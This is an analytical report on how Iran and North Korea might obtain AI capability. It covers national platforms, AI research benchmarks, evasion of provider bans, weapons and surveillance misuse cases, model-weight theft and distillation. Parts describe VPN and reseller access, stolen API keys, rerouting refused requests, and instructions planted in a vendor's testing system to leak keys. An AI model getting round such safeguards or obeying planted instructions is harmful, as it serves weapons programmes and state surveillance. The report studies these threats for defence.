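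Running the servers also takes competent engineers. The MI250 is older than the compact number formats in which DeepSeek stores its weights, and part of the work of running the model on it was getting correct answers. This takes engineering talent rather than research talent, and both countries appear to have some of it.

AI agents can use far more tokens than office staff. In the virtual cell project, agents spent about a month trying to improve computer models of living cells and used 75.1 billion tokens on DeepSeek's service, though most of these were text the agents had already sent and the service had stored. The ministry would take more than a year to use that many tokens. A state that wants to run large numbers of agents therefore needs many more chips than one that wants a chatbot for its officials, even if it never trains a model.

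### What Iran's national platform consists of

Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform on 15 March 2025. Its developers worked with Sharif University of Technology, which the European Union, Britain and Japan have sanctioned over its part in military and missile projects, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). Iran International is a London-based Persian-language broadcaster critical of the government. In TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security*, a Sharif developer described four layers, from bottom to top: a data centre, software to manage it, language models and other applications, and a "studio" where companies and the public can use the tools.

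Officials stress the platform's independence. Afshin said it lets Iran use domestic algorithms "without relying on foreign APIs", according to *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway* by CISTC, the Iranian government's centre for international scientific cooperation. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes behind the project, said at the ceremony that the platform would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* calls the technology entirely indigenous, but also reports that Rabiei said the platform uses local tools and open-source software. In CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, Afshin describes the approach as using and localising successful global models.

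These statements are consistent if the platform runs foreign open-weight models on Iranian servers. An official could truthfully call such a platform independent of foreign providers even though foreigners made the models. None of these accounts names the underlying models, which could be DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or something else.

The timetable also suggests that the developers adapted existing models. Afshin said that a team of about 100 people built the platform in five months. Training a model like V4-Flash in that time would have required about 600 H100-class chips running continuously. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* says a new GPU farm made the platform possible, but Afshin said at the launch that the infrastructure would be operational "within days". If he was right, the team finished the prototype before the farm came into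 service, so it can't have used the full farm to train its models.

At the same launch, Afshin announced plans for a large Persian language model that would reduce Iran's dependence on foreign ones. This suggests that the platform did not already have a strong Iranian model. Some of its components may well be Iranian, however, since the head of a company that makes Persian-language software names the platform as a customer in ANA's *Iranian Firm Uses AI to Develop LLM for Persian Language*.

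Iran most likely downloaded one or more foreign models, adapted them to Persian and added its own software. Outsiders could check this if Iran published the weights, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's structure and usually its token vocabulary. Adapting a model would also be sensible. Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative in the project, admitted at the launch that Iran did badly on AI indicators compared with its neighbours and pointed to a falling number of research articles.

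### Whether AI can stand in for missing researchers

The case for a lasting talent shortage assumes that people have to do the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models can take over one part of it, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. In a published example that was not used in the scoring, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million that will train the best small model. Iran would face much the same problem if it trained a Persian model.

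The AI under test described each experiment to a second AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported back. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, and gave them the same coding assistant and the same 40 hours of chip time. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem, giving it a score of 2 if it matched that attempt's result in half the chip time.

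The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months. Opus 5.5 stood out more for reaching good results quickly than for the quality of its final results, which were only about 14% better than the experts'.

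Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so a state barred from Anthropic's services would have to use it secretly. Among the other models tested, GLM 5.3 scored 0.59 and Kimi K3 scored 0.45. Both come from Chinese developers whose earlier models DeepSeek counted among the leading open ones. GLM 5.3 still reached 89% of the experts' final result, which might be very useful to a country with few experts. But in these tests, both models relied on a closed model to write their code. A state that used only downloaded models would have to use a weaker one for coding, and *TasteVal* does not measure how much that would reduce performance.

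A state short of talent also has a lower starting point than the experts in the study. If, hypothetically, its researchers were a quarter as efficient as those experts, a model at the level of GLM 5.3 would make its experiments about 2.4 times as efficient, and one at the level of Opus 5.5 about nine times. The open model would add nothing to the state's research ability if it could keep a secret account for Opus 5.5, but would be worth the whole factor of 2.4 if it could not. Even if the state had an account, the closed model might refuse to help. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn left an earlier model, Fable 5.0, out of the study because it refused most of them.

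AI is worse at other parts of the job. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, so that the models had to work out whether they were making progress, the scores of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. Humans had also already chosen the problem in *TasteVal*. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing. People also steered the virtual cell project, which relied on DeepSeek models.

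Jaffe and Sherburn also found no truly new idea in the 540 AI solutions they examined. That matters much less for Iran, which would mostly be combining published methods, than for a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors. Iran's bigger problem would be keeping large training runs stable, which *TasteVal* doesn't test. Every problem in *TasteVal* fits on one chip, so it offers no evidence on whether a model could fix the kind of loss spikes DeepSeek had in a run on a thousand chips.

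Choosing experiments better cuts the time a team spends on trials, but the final training run for a design like V4-Flash still takes about 2.1 million chip-hours. AI researchers would therefore help North Korea very little with training large models as long as it has only a handful of old GPUs. They could help Iran considerably more, and the larger its GPU farm really is, the more they could help.

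## Using closed AI services from countries barred from them

Claude Opus 5.5 and the other leading American models are officially unavailable in Iran and North Korea. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, and OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from North Korea. People working for both governments have used American models anyway. The companies have published enough cases to show how these users gain access, what they obtain and what they lose when they are banned.

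### How barred users get in

A provider judges a customer's location mainly from an internet address, a phone number and a payment card, and a determined user can get all three from another country. Anthropic found Iranian state propagandists connecting through VPNs, which route traffic through a server abroad, and registering with foreign phone numbers. An Iranian malware operation did not need to pay because it used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations.

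Other users in barred countries buy access from resellers, who open many accounts under false identities and pool them. The provider then sees the reseller instead of the person asking the question. One such service had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a growing range of software for registering and pooling accounts. The state-linked groups that Google found using or trying these tools were Chinese, but much of the software is free to download, so Iranians and North Koreans could use it too.

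Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A secret weapons programme that relies on a reseller has to trust it with its work despite this risk.

The remaining route is to steal access. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer, and thieves find keys that companies have left in public code or take them during break-ins. The thief uses the AI at the key owner's expense, and the provider records the use under the owner's account. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used a single key for about three weeks. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports a thriving black market in API keys. None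 of these cases involved Iran or North Korea, but North Korean hackers already break into cryptocurrency companies and could steal API keys in those break-ins.

### What the provider can do

A provider can refuse requests, log them, ban the people behind them and warn governments. Refusals can come from the model itself or from a classifier, a separate program that screens the traffic. Anthropic can make customers prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country such as Iran, and it bans those who fail. Once its investigators identify who is behind an account, they look for linked accounts and ban those too.

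A provider can also protect its best models more heavily than the rest, so a barred user with a working account may not be able to use them. In the misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026, users worked with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the more capable Fable and Mythos models came up only in one case of distillation. In another case, a researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve sought help with bird flu experiments. Classifiers on the newer models kept blocking the work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks. Anthropic judged that most of the help they gave was clerical.

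Some services that pass requests to a model keep no record of them, which leaves gaps in what the provider can review later. The provider also cannot track its model's output once the user copies it elsewhere. It can see a draft of a propaganda campaign or a piece of software, but it often needs outside evidence to find out whether anyone used it.

### The weapons cell in Yemen

Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the closest documented example of AI making up for a shortage of skilled people. It involved a cell working in northern Yemen. Anthropic did not name an organisation behind the cell, but the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports, have controlled most of the north for about a decade.

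The cell had three weapons programmes:

- a guided rocket that carried a cheap flight computer, comparable to a phone, and would home in on its target at the end of its flight;
- a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from northern Yemen to Tel Aviv;
- a family of missiles called R2000, including a version with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its booster and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound.

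All three needed guidance, navigation and control software, which works out where a vehicle is and keeps it stable and on course. A team of specialist engineers would normally write it, but the cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. Claude adapted a freely available autopilot to the flight computer, wrote and tuned control software and ran a flight simulation. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code.

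Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through. Guidance software is hard to police because a civilian drone needs much of the same code as a rocket.

The cell fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude again for help, this time to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with outside partners, but the cell had already built simulation tools that work offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB.

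This is good evidence that an AI model did engineers' work, but weaker evidence that it did it well. A rocket can fail as easily because of its motor or a loose fin as because of its software, and Anthropic could see only part of the programme. The only field test Anthropic reported was of the guided rocket. A range target for a ballistic missile, or the name of a hypersonic design, shows what the programme hoped to build more than how far it had got.

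Claude also replaced only some of the people a missile programme needs. Anthropic found that the users in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. The Yemeni cell could launch a rocket and used Claude in place of engineers for the software.

The cell mostly wanted a competent programmer who was always available, and an open model might have filled that role. Nobody has measured how much slower the cell would have been with the best open coding model of the time. A downloaded model fine-tuned to stop refusing would have blocked fewer requests, and outsiders might never have heard about the failed test. After the ban, the cell could still use such a model to write changes to its software, then try them out with the simulation tools without firing a rocket.

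### Iranian users of Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five groups of users that it links to Iran or its government.

| Users | What they used Claude for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Three state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, false personas and posts in six languages | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread some of the content |
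| Two domestic security units | Surveillance software and analysis of 155,216 tweets | One unit harvested social media identities with a disguised browser extension, and the other picked out 39 opposition accounts |
| A group interested in Israel and Jewish organisations abroad | Automated profiling from public sources, and disguising malware | It profiled hundreds of people |
| A group tracking the US Navy | Targeting handbooks compiled from public data, and parts of a domestic surveillance system | It produced targeting recommendations and a list of US personnel |
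| A malware operation aimed at people in Iran | Spying software, false login pages and tools for stealing email | It built and tested the tools, but did not use Claude for live attacks |

Several of these users treated Claude as additional staff. The three propaganda bodies had it draft plans that Anthropic thought would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. The plans included a nine-part international influence programme and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One of the security units, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do the work of an engineering department.

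Iran has plenty of programmers, but a provincial security office cannot necessarily hire them. Many government offices may have no engineers to spare. AI is most useful to those offices, and they also seem likely customers for a national platform running downloaded models.

Whether Claude refused a request depended heavily on how openly harmful it was. Claude refused when the security units asked directly for profiles of people or for propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. In the malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when a request's purpose was harder to see. Refusals are therefore least effective against requests that look like ordinary software engineering, which is the help an understaffed office needs most.

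The propagandists tried to hide their locations but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and their documents carried their institution's branding. Anthropic matched these details with public information about the people involved. From the two security units, it learned of a seven-department organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and of a shared case-management system called Arman. A subject's file in Arman includes their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

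APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, has also used Google's Gemini. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in late 2025 APT42 used the model to find official email addresses and research its targets' business contacts. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and had it invent a person the target might want to talk to. It also used the model to translate, write code and debug malicious tools. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had identified.

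Iranian influence operators also used Gemini for research and political satire. Google did not find what they produced in circulation and saw no breakthrough in their capabilities. OpenAI has also banned accounts with alleged links to Iran, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors*.

### North Korea's IT workers and hackers

Anthropic's September 2026 report does not include a North Korean case, but its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes at length how North Korean IT workers used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies and then to do the work. Some of the employers were in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to Anthropic (2025).

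The workers seemed unable to carry out basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. They used it mostly for the job itself, with building user interfaces for websites and apps making up 61% of their activity and general programming another 26%. North Korea used to have to give people long technical training before they could hold such jobs. If Anthropic is right, the country can now use people with much less training, who rely on a foreign company's model for the skills they lack.

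This seems at odds with the view that North Korea has many capable programmers. Heavy use of AI is only weak evidence that these workers lack skill, since good programmers also let AI write routine code. The stronger evidence is that they reportedly needed help with simple things. But Anthropic found the accounts by following up public reports and tips from other companies, and it probably saw more of the workers who used Claude all day than of those who rarely used it. The weakest workers may well depend completely on AI while North Korea's best hackers do not.

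OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes similar schemes, in which accounts produced application materials for remote IT jobs. The behaviour matched what others had reported about North Korean workers, but OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It suspected that some were contractors who filled in applications or looked after computers for the core group, including in the United States. Blocking North Korean internet addresses would not stop a scheme with helpers in the United States.

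North Korean hacking groups have used closed models too. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry, had used Gemini to research companies, technical jobs and salaries. Real recruiters make the same requests, so there is little reason for a model to refuse them. In May, Google reported a more ambitious use by APT45, another North Korean group, which had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google thought it would be impractical to manage so many exploits without AI.

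OpenAI is more cautious about a group of Korean-language accounts that it banned in 2025. The users worked on malware, stole passwords from browsers and drafted phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. Their language and working hours were also consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) does not attribute the accounts to North Korea. The working hours are weak evidence, since South Korea is in the same time zone.

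OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these users abilities beyond what was already publicly available. It also found no sign that they had used ChatGPT to write the malware in the attacks Trellix described. Each account was used for one kind of task, and many of the requests would have been innocent if someone else had made them.

### Closed and local models side by side

Some users run a local model and still make the effort to access a closed one. Anthropic caught a Chinese defence researcher with apparent links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences using Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts as targets and planned how to use jamming aircraft against them. The researcher developed 12 versions with Claude, and partway through changed the default scenario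 to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the new software to it. Claude therefore helped to build a system that could use a model no outsider could monitor or switch off. Similarly, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran entirely on the service's own machines with local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but did not affect the system.

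The hacking group Kimsuky, which appears to run models offline, has also used ChatGPT. The closed model may be better at difficult programming, while the local one may be needed for secret data or for work that must continue for years without a foreign company's permission. Habit and price may also help explain why the group uses both. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns that had used ChatGPT to criticise American AI and technology policy, but the company could not tell why they had chosen an American model.

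China has excellent models of its own, so these choices suggest that local models could not fully replace closed ones in 2026. Iran and North Korea have less hardware, and the models they run locally may be smaller and slower than those in a Chinese defence laboratory. If so, a working Claude account would be even more useful to them.

### What a ban costs the user

A banned user loses some time, because getting a replacement account takes effort. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that supplied Claude to life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks he was doing his development work through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

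Suppose that a hacking group gets 30 days of work out of each account and needs three days to replace it. It then loses

3 ÷ (30 + 3) ≈ 9%

of its working time. To take away a quarter of the group's time, the provider would have to catch it after every nine days of use, since 3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25%. The figures are invented, but the activist with the stolen keys did manage a month. For a team writing propaganda, a loss of 9% is a nuisance. It could matter a good deal more to a group in the middle of an attack, when losing its AI for three days might give the victim time to notice.

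A ban also does not remove anything the user has already saved. The Yemeni cell kept its simulation tools and the Malian intelligence service kept its surveillance system, both written with help from a closed model. Such software can last far longer than an account, so closed access is a little like downloading a model, even though the user never gets the model itself.

When a model refuses a request, the user may just go elsewhere. The platform for life scientists had a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but he later asked it to edit status reports that suggested his colleagues had gone ahead without its help.

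Exposure is probably the greater drawback, especially for a weapons programme. In the past, governments and UN investigators mostly learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In the Yemeni case, an American company could read the cell's requests while the cell was still trying to make its rocket work. The company's partners then heard about a weapon that had not yet flown successfully.

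Closed access has therefore slowed these users and revealed a good deal about them, but it has not kept them out. The threat of exposure could still keep some of their most sensitive work off closed services. A cautious state that avoids these services gives up very little if it can download a model nearly as good, but it gives up AI help altogether if its only alternative is to do the work by hand.

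### Why the published cases lean towards closed models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that can see only their own services, so it can greatly overstate closed models' share of misuse. Suppose that 100 groups misuse closed models and another 100 misuse local ones. Providers catch 30 of the groups using closed models, while three of those using local models are discovered by accident. Closed models would then account for 91% of the 33 published cases, even though their true share was 50%.

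OpenAI learned about the Chinese police operations only because one participant used ChatGPT to edit his reports. According to OpenAI, the reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed, mostly Chinese AI models. If he had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would probably never have known about the operations. Anthropic likewise found the Chinese defence researcher's private model and the Malian system through someone who was also using Claude.

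Even when providers catch someone, they miss part of what that person is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding users who seemed to combine several AI models. One provider may find an operation's translations in its logs while the planning or the malware is on another company's machines or the user's own.

The published cases are not a random sample of misuse on closed services. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report and says they are not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, chosen because investigators knew enough about what the users had done. The share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the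 second, but they note that better detection may explain part of the rise. Samples chosen this way can't be used to estimate how many state hackers use Claude, let alone other models.

Careless users are also easier to identify, as when the Iranian propagandists named their own institutions. A more disciplined unit might use the same model for months and look like an ordinary software company in the record, or not appear at all. So the reports probably understate how much states use closed models too, even though they overstate those models' share of states' total AI use.

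Each ban the companies publish advertises the value of their monitoring, which is a reason for some caution about how they interpret a case, particularly when they estimate how much AI helped. They also report embarrassing facts, such as surveillance tools that their safeguards failed to block and a customer who returned within days, and these admissions are easier to believe than a claim that the safeguards worked.

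The Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated Xanthorox, an underground tool whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI, and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. The group concluded that attackers have trouble developing custom models and rely on mature ones instead. This finding is about criminal markets, however, and a state with its own servers and engineers has more choice. Google acknowledges that it has no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools.

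Investigators can partly correct the bias by looking at what attackers leave behind. In 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal group's code for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an administration tool. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was Gemini. But code like this looks much the same whether it comes from another company's closed service or a model on the attacker's own computer. To tell the difference, investigators usually need to see the attacker's machines.

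## Stolen and copied models, and help from Russia and China

A provider can ban a state's hackers from its service, but it can't take back model weights they have copied. Very few attackers could steal the best closed models, though, and a thief without chips couldn't run them. This weakens the argument that restricting open release is pointless because hostile states would steal those models anyway. A state can also get some of the same benefit by training its own model on a closed model's answers, or by asking Russia or China for help.

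### What a thief has to do

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and the US government. Many of the methods are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribing staff, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into a building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other targets.

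A thief usually has to combine several of them. The first might give access to an employee's laptop, the second to an account with more permissions, and the third to the machines that hold the weights. The thief must then copy the weights without anyone stopping the transfer. A leading model's weights take up a terabyte or more, roughly as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At 100 megabytes a second, a terabyte takes less than three hours to copy. If the company limits transfers out of those machines to one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

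The large size of a model's weights does not by itself protect them from theft. In a criminal case that Anthropic described in September 2026, hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. But that was customer data, which many of a company's systems need to read. A developer can guard a model's weights more tightly because very few systems need to read them in full.

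To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) and enough computing power to run it. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. But a stolen model needs about as many chips as an open one of the same size, and North Korea's known graphics cards could not load either model.

### How well companies can defend their weights

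RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A company at a given level should be able to stop most attacks from the matching class and those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups with higher priorities elsewhere |
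| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A dedicated team that prepares its attack for one target |

RAND does not assign North Korea or Iran to a class of attacker. Judging by their thefts, North Korea's best groups probably belong with the attackers at SL4, and Iran's best may too. RAND repeats an old estimate, originally from a defector, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Even half that amount would fund a large programme.

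Leading AI companies do not seem ready for such attackers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that stealing the weights of its better-protected models would be difficult for most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. It made the same exclusions six months later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the original report. Anthropic also said that no leading developer could yet reliably stop such attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, puts these companies at roughly SL3, one level below what RAND recommends for defending against ordinary state operations.

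Anthropic's defences include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, and hardware security keys. It blacked out its caveats about six of its ten main controls, so outsiders can't tell how well those controls work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including protection against the theft of its models. A company has little reason to exaggerate this weakness, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that a capable state would have a real chance of stealing them.

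### Whether any state has done it

A search of public reports found no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024 after an employee of an early customer passed it on. Both leaks came from people who already had legitimate access.

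Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 from the state hacking groups and influence operations it tracks. This is some evidence that model theft was not yet a routine aim of North Korean or Iranian hackers. It is much weaker evidence about the most skilled groups. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never become public.

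A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel booking and financial platforms turned to the AI industry, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused the system to reveal the vendor's keys to several AI services. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. It also tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

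This group wanted access to the model, not necessarily its weights, which would have been harder to get. Its failure is therefore some evidence of how well Anthropic can keep out criminals, but little evidence of how a patient intelligence service would fare. The group stole from the smaller vendor easily, which is more worrying because a leading developer depends on many such companies.

### North Korea's thieves and hired workers

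North Korea has more experience with large digital thefts than almost any other state. In February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. They first compromised the computer of a developer at the company whose wallet software Bybit used. Someone trying to steal a model might well start the same way, by compromising a supplier whose staff the target trusts.

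The last step is very different, however. The hackers can empty a cryptocurrency wallet by getting the owner to approve one fraudulent transaction, which becomes irreversible within minutes. To steal a model, they have to move a terabyte past systems designed to detect large transfers. The regime can spend stolen cryptocurrency, but it would need servers to run a stolen model or a buyer to sell it to. A good hacking team probably earns the regime more by attacking another exchange.

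North Korea might also steal models through its citizens who hold remote technology jobs under false names. Placing a candidate in the target company is one of RAND's 38 methods, and North Korea has done it at hundreds of companies, though mainly to collect salaries. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and demanded ransoms.

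A job at an AI company does not automatically give access to the weights. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees and gives 40 of them direct access to the weights. A worker placed at random would have a 1% chance of being one of the 40. If every access also needs a second person's approval, even one of those 40 could not copy the weights alone. RAND's measures for SL3 reduce the number of people with access and make everyone else use software that answers requests without letting anyone copy the weights. An ordinary employee could still help outside hackers get into the internal network.

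It may be easier for North Korea to get its people hired by a contractor. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use models including Mythos Preview, which was then one of Anthropic's most capable models and not on general release. They could use it for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the weights, and nobody has publicly linked them to a state.

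Anthropic also disclosed that about 50,000 people working for such vendors had used its models for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Only the vendors had vetted these workers, and North Korean IT workers specialise in passing this sort of remote check. There is no evidence that any North Koreans were among the 50,000, but a contractor's job would have given one less restricted access to Claude than an ordinary paying customer had.

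Hired workers could also pick up research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some secrets, so limiting outgoing data would not stop this. In 2023, a hacker broke into an OpenAI staff forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker had no government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

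A secret method for training large models better is of little use to a state that can't train them. North Korea could perhaps trade it to Russia or China. Iran might use it directly if its GPU farm is as large as officials imply.

### How distillation works

Distillation does not require a break-in. Developers call the model that gives the answers the "teacher" and the model they train on them the "student". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When someone does it to another company's closed model without permission, the work goes roughly like this:

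1. The developer picks a student, which is usually a model that has already been through pre-training.
2. It collects prompts for the abilities it wants to copy, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems.
3. It sends the prompts to the teacher, spreading them over many accounts so that no single one stands out.
4. It discards bad answers, often with the help of another model that grades them.
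5. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, tests it, and collects more examples where the student is still weak.

The student learns to produce answers similar to the teacher's without access to the teacher's weights. How well it does so depends partly on how capable it already was. The teacher's intermediate reasoning is especially useful, just as worked solutions help a pupil more than a list of correct answers. Providers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and people who want to distil a model try to make it output the full version.

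Anthropic tested its protections by training models on transcripts collected with and without them. The protections clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the protections as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it learns from, and Anthropic found that it can become better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects.

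Distillation can take very little computing. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and the model trained on them gets noticeably better at tasks such as coding or hacking. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 million tokens, and fine-tuning V4-Flash on them would take about seven chip-hours. The transcripts would cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

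Even North Korea's four Titan XP cards could train a very small student model this way. Training a model with one billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which the cards could finish overnight. The result would be a weak model that was better than before at one narrow job.

### Who has been caught

Anthropic reported that it had caught seven Chinese companies distilling Claude since February 2026.

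| Company | What Anthropic observed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude | No period given |
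| MiniMax | Ran a reselling service through a shell company, probably to collect transcripts | No period given |

Alibaba's requests to Anthropic's models peaked at nearly 3 million a day, sent from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. It used the transcripts to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

These counts do not measure how much the companies gained. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic came from customers who thought they were using a Chinese model while the company passed their requests to Claude. Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a distillation campaign, which probably depends on the laboratory's own ability. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so it has an interest in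 presenting their progress as copying. Its evidence that the campaigns took place is much stronger than any estimate of how capable the Chinese models would have been without them.

Google has seen similar attempts to copy Gemini by private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A developer of a Persian model would want to do much the same in Persian. Google detected the campaign as it happened and reduced what the attackers could learn from it.

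### Why it suits Beijing's companies better than Tehran or Pyongyang

None of the campaigns Anthropic described came from Iran or North Korea. Both countries have people who know how to run false accounts, and a small campaign would not need many accounts. Twenty accounts each sending 50 prompts a day would collect 10,000 answers in ten days, at a rate that could pass for ordinary use.

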